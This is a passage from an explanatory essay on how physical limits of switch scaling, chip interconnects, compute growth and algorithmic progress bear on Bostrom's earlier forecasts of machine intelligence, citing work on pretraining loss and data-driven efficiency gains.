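The reasons were physical as well as financial. In *Limits to Binary Logic Switch Scaling* (2003), Zhirnov, Cavin and colleagues argued that most electronic replacements could never be much better than silicon. They considered an ideal switch that moves a single electron over an energy barrier and uses the least energy physics allows. Such a switch could be only about six times smaller than the transistors the industry was already planning for 2016. Packed together and running at full speed, these switches would give off at least 5 megawatts of heat per square centimetre,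 over 800 times as much as the surface of the Sun. Cooling systems could remove at most about 1,000 watts from the same area, so designers would have to give up most of the density or most of the speed.

The argument applies to any switch that wastes its energy in each operation, whether it is made of silicon, a nanotube or a single molecule. To beat silicon by a wide margin, a device had to lose much less energy, as rod logic and reversible circuits were supposed to. Nobody could build rod logic, and Ice River, the best-known recent reversible circuit, saved about 30 percent of the energy.

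AI also turned out not to need a very small computer. Neural networks mostly do multiplications and additions that many chips can work on at the same time, so a company that needs more computing power can put more chips in a bigger building. The distance between chips is less of a problem than the 1990s forecasts might suggest. A signal in an optical fibre crosses a 200-metre hall in about a microsecond, 1,500 times faster than a nerve signal crosses a brain, although network switches add further delay. Fitting the computer into a cubic centimetre mattered for running one mind a million times as fast as a human, which nobody has needed to do to build useful AI.

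The chips need fast connections to each other. Each Rubin chip can exchange 3 terabytes a second with others in its rack, about 240,000 times the speed of a 100-megabit-per-second home connection. Because home connections are so much slower, linking volunteers' computers over the internet, which Bostrom saw as a possible bonus, has not become the usual way to train large AI models.

The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. If energy efficiency doubles every 2.7 years, efficiency gains account for a little over a quarter of this growth on a logarithmic scale, and the rest requires more electricity.

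### What better algorithms did to the forecasts

Hardware was only part of what made AI more capable. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in December 2026 that algorithmic progress had dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years. Researchers usually use "algorithmic progress" to mean changes to methods or data that let a model reach the same ability with less computing.

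*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) discusses pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before developers train it further to solve problems and follow instructions. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports Kaplan's main examples. Three OpenAI models, GPT-4o, o1 and o3, had almost the same loss but scored 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than any of them but scored 137, below o1 and o3. The later training that made the difference also takes computing power, so these examples do not completely separate the effects of algorithms from those of hardware.

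Anthropic's figures for total computing are stronger evidence. It trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some of the most capable of their time, with fewer than 10^26 operations each. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, adds that this includes the later training. A reply there points out that the largest models could have used more, since the claim covers only "most" of the models.

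In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) measured progress directly by training small models with the published methods and data sets of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data reduced the computing needed for a given ability 12-fold, and better models reduced it 3.7-fold. Together they reduced it about 44-fold in six years. This is equivalent to efficiency doubling every 13 months, close to the faster of the two hardware rates Bostrom considered. Their largest runs used only 10^19 operations, so the result may not hold for the biggest models.

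The benefit of a better algorithm can also depend on how much computing power is available. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites a comparison of the transformer, the design behind current language models, with an older design, the LSTM. Switching to the transformer was equivalent to a 6-fold increase in computing power when training used 10^15 operations, and a 28-fold increase at 10^17. Researchers using 1997 computers might have tried the transformer and seen little reason to prefer it.

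A forecast that compares hardware with a fixed estimate for the brain therefore ignores the cost of training and the fact that a given ability needs less computing as methods and data improve. Bostrom's figures of 10^14 and 10^17 operations per second are speeds for running a mind that already exists, but today's developers also have to pay for all the operations needed to create one.

Bostrom suggested that a machine could learn as a child does. At 10^17 operations a second, twenty years of learning would take 6 × 10^25 operations, close to the 10^26 that Anthropic gives as an upper limit for most of its 2026 models. At 10^14 operations a second, it would take 6 × 10^22. The 100-megawatt data centre could in principle perform 6 × 10^25 operations in about 12 hours.
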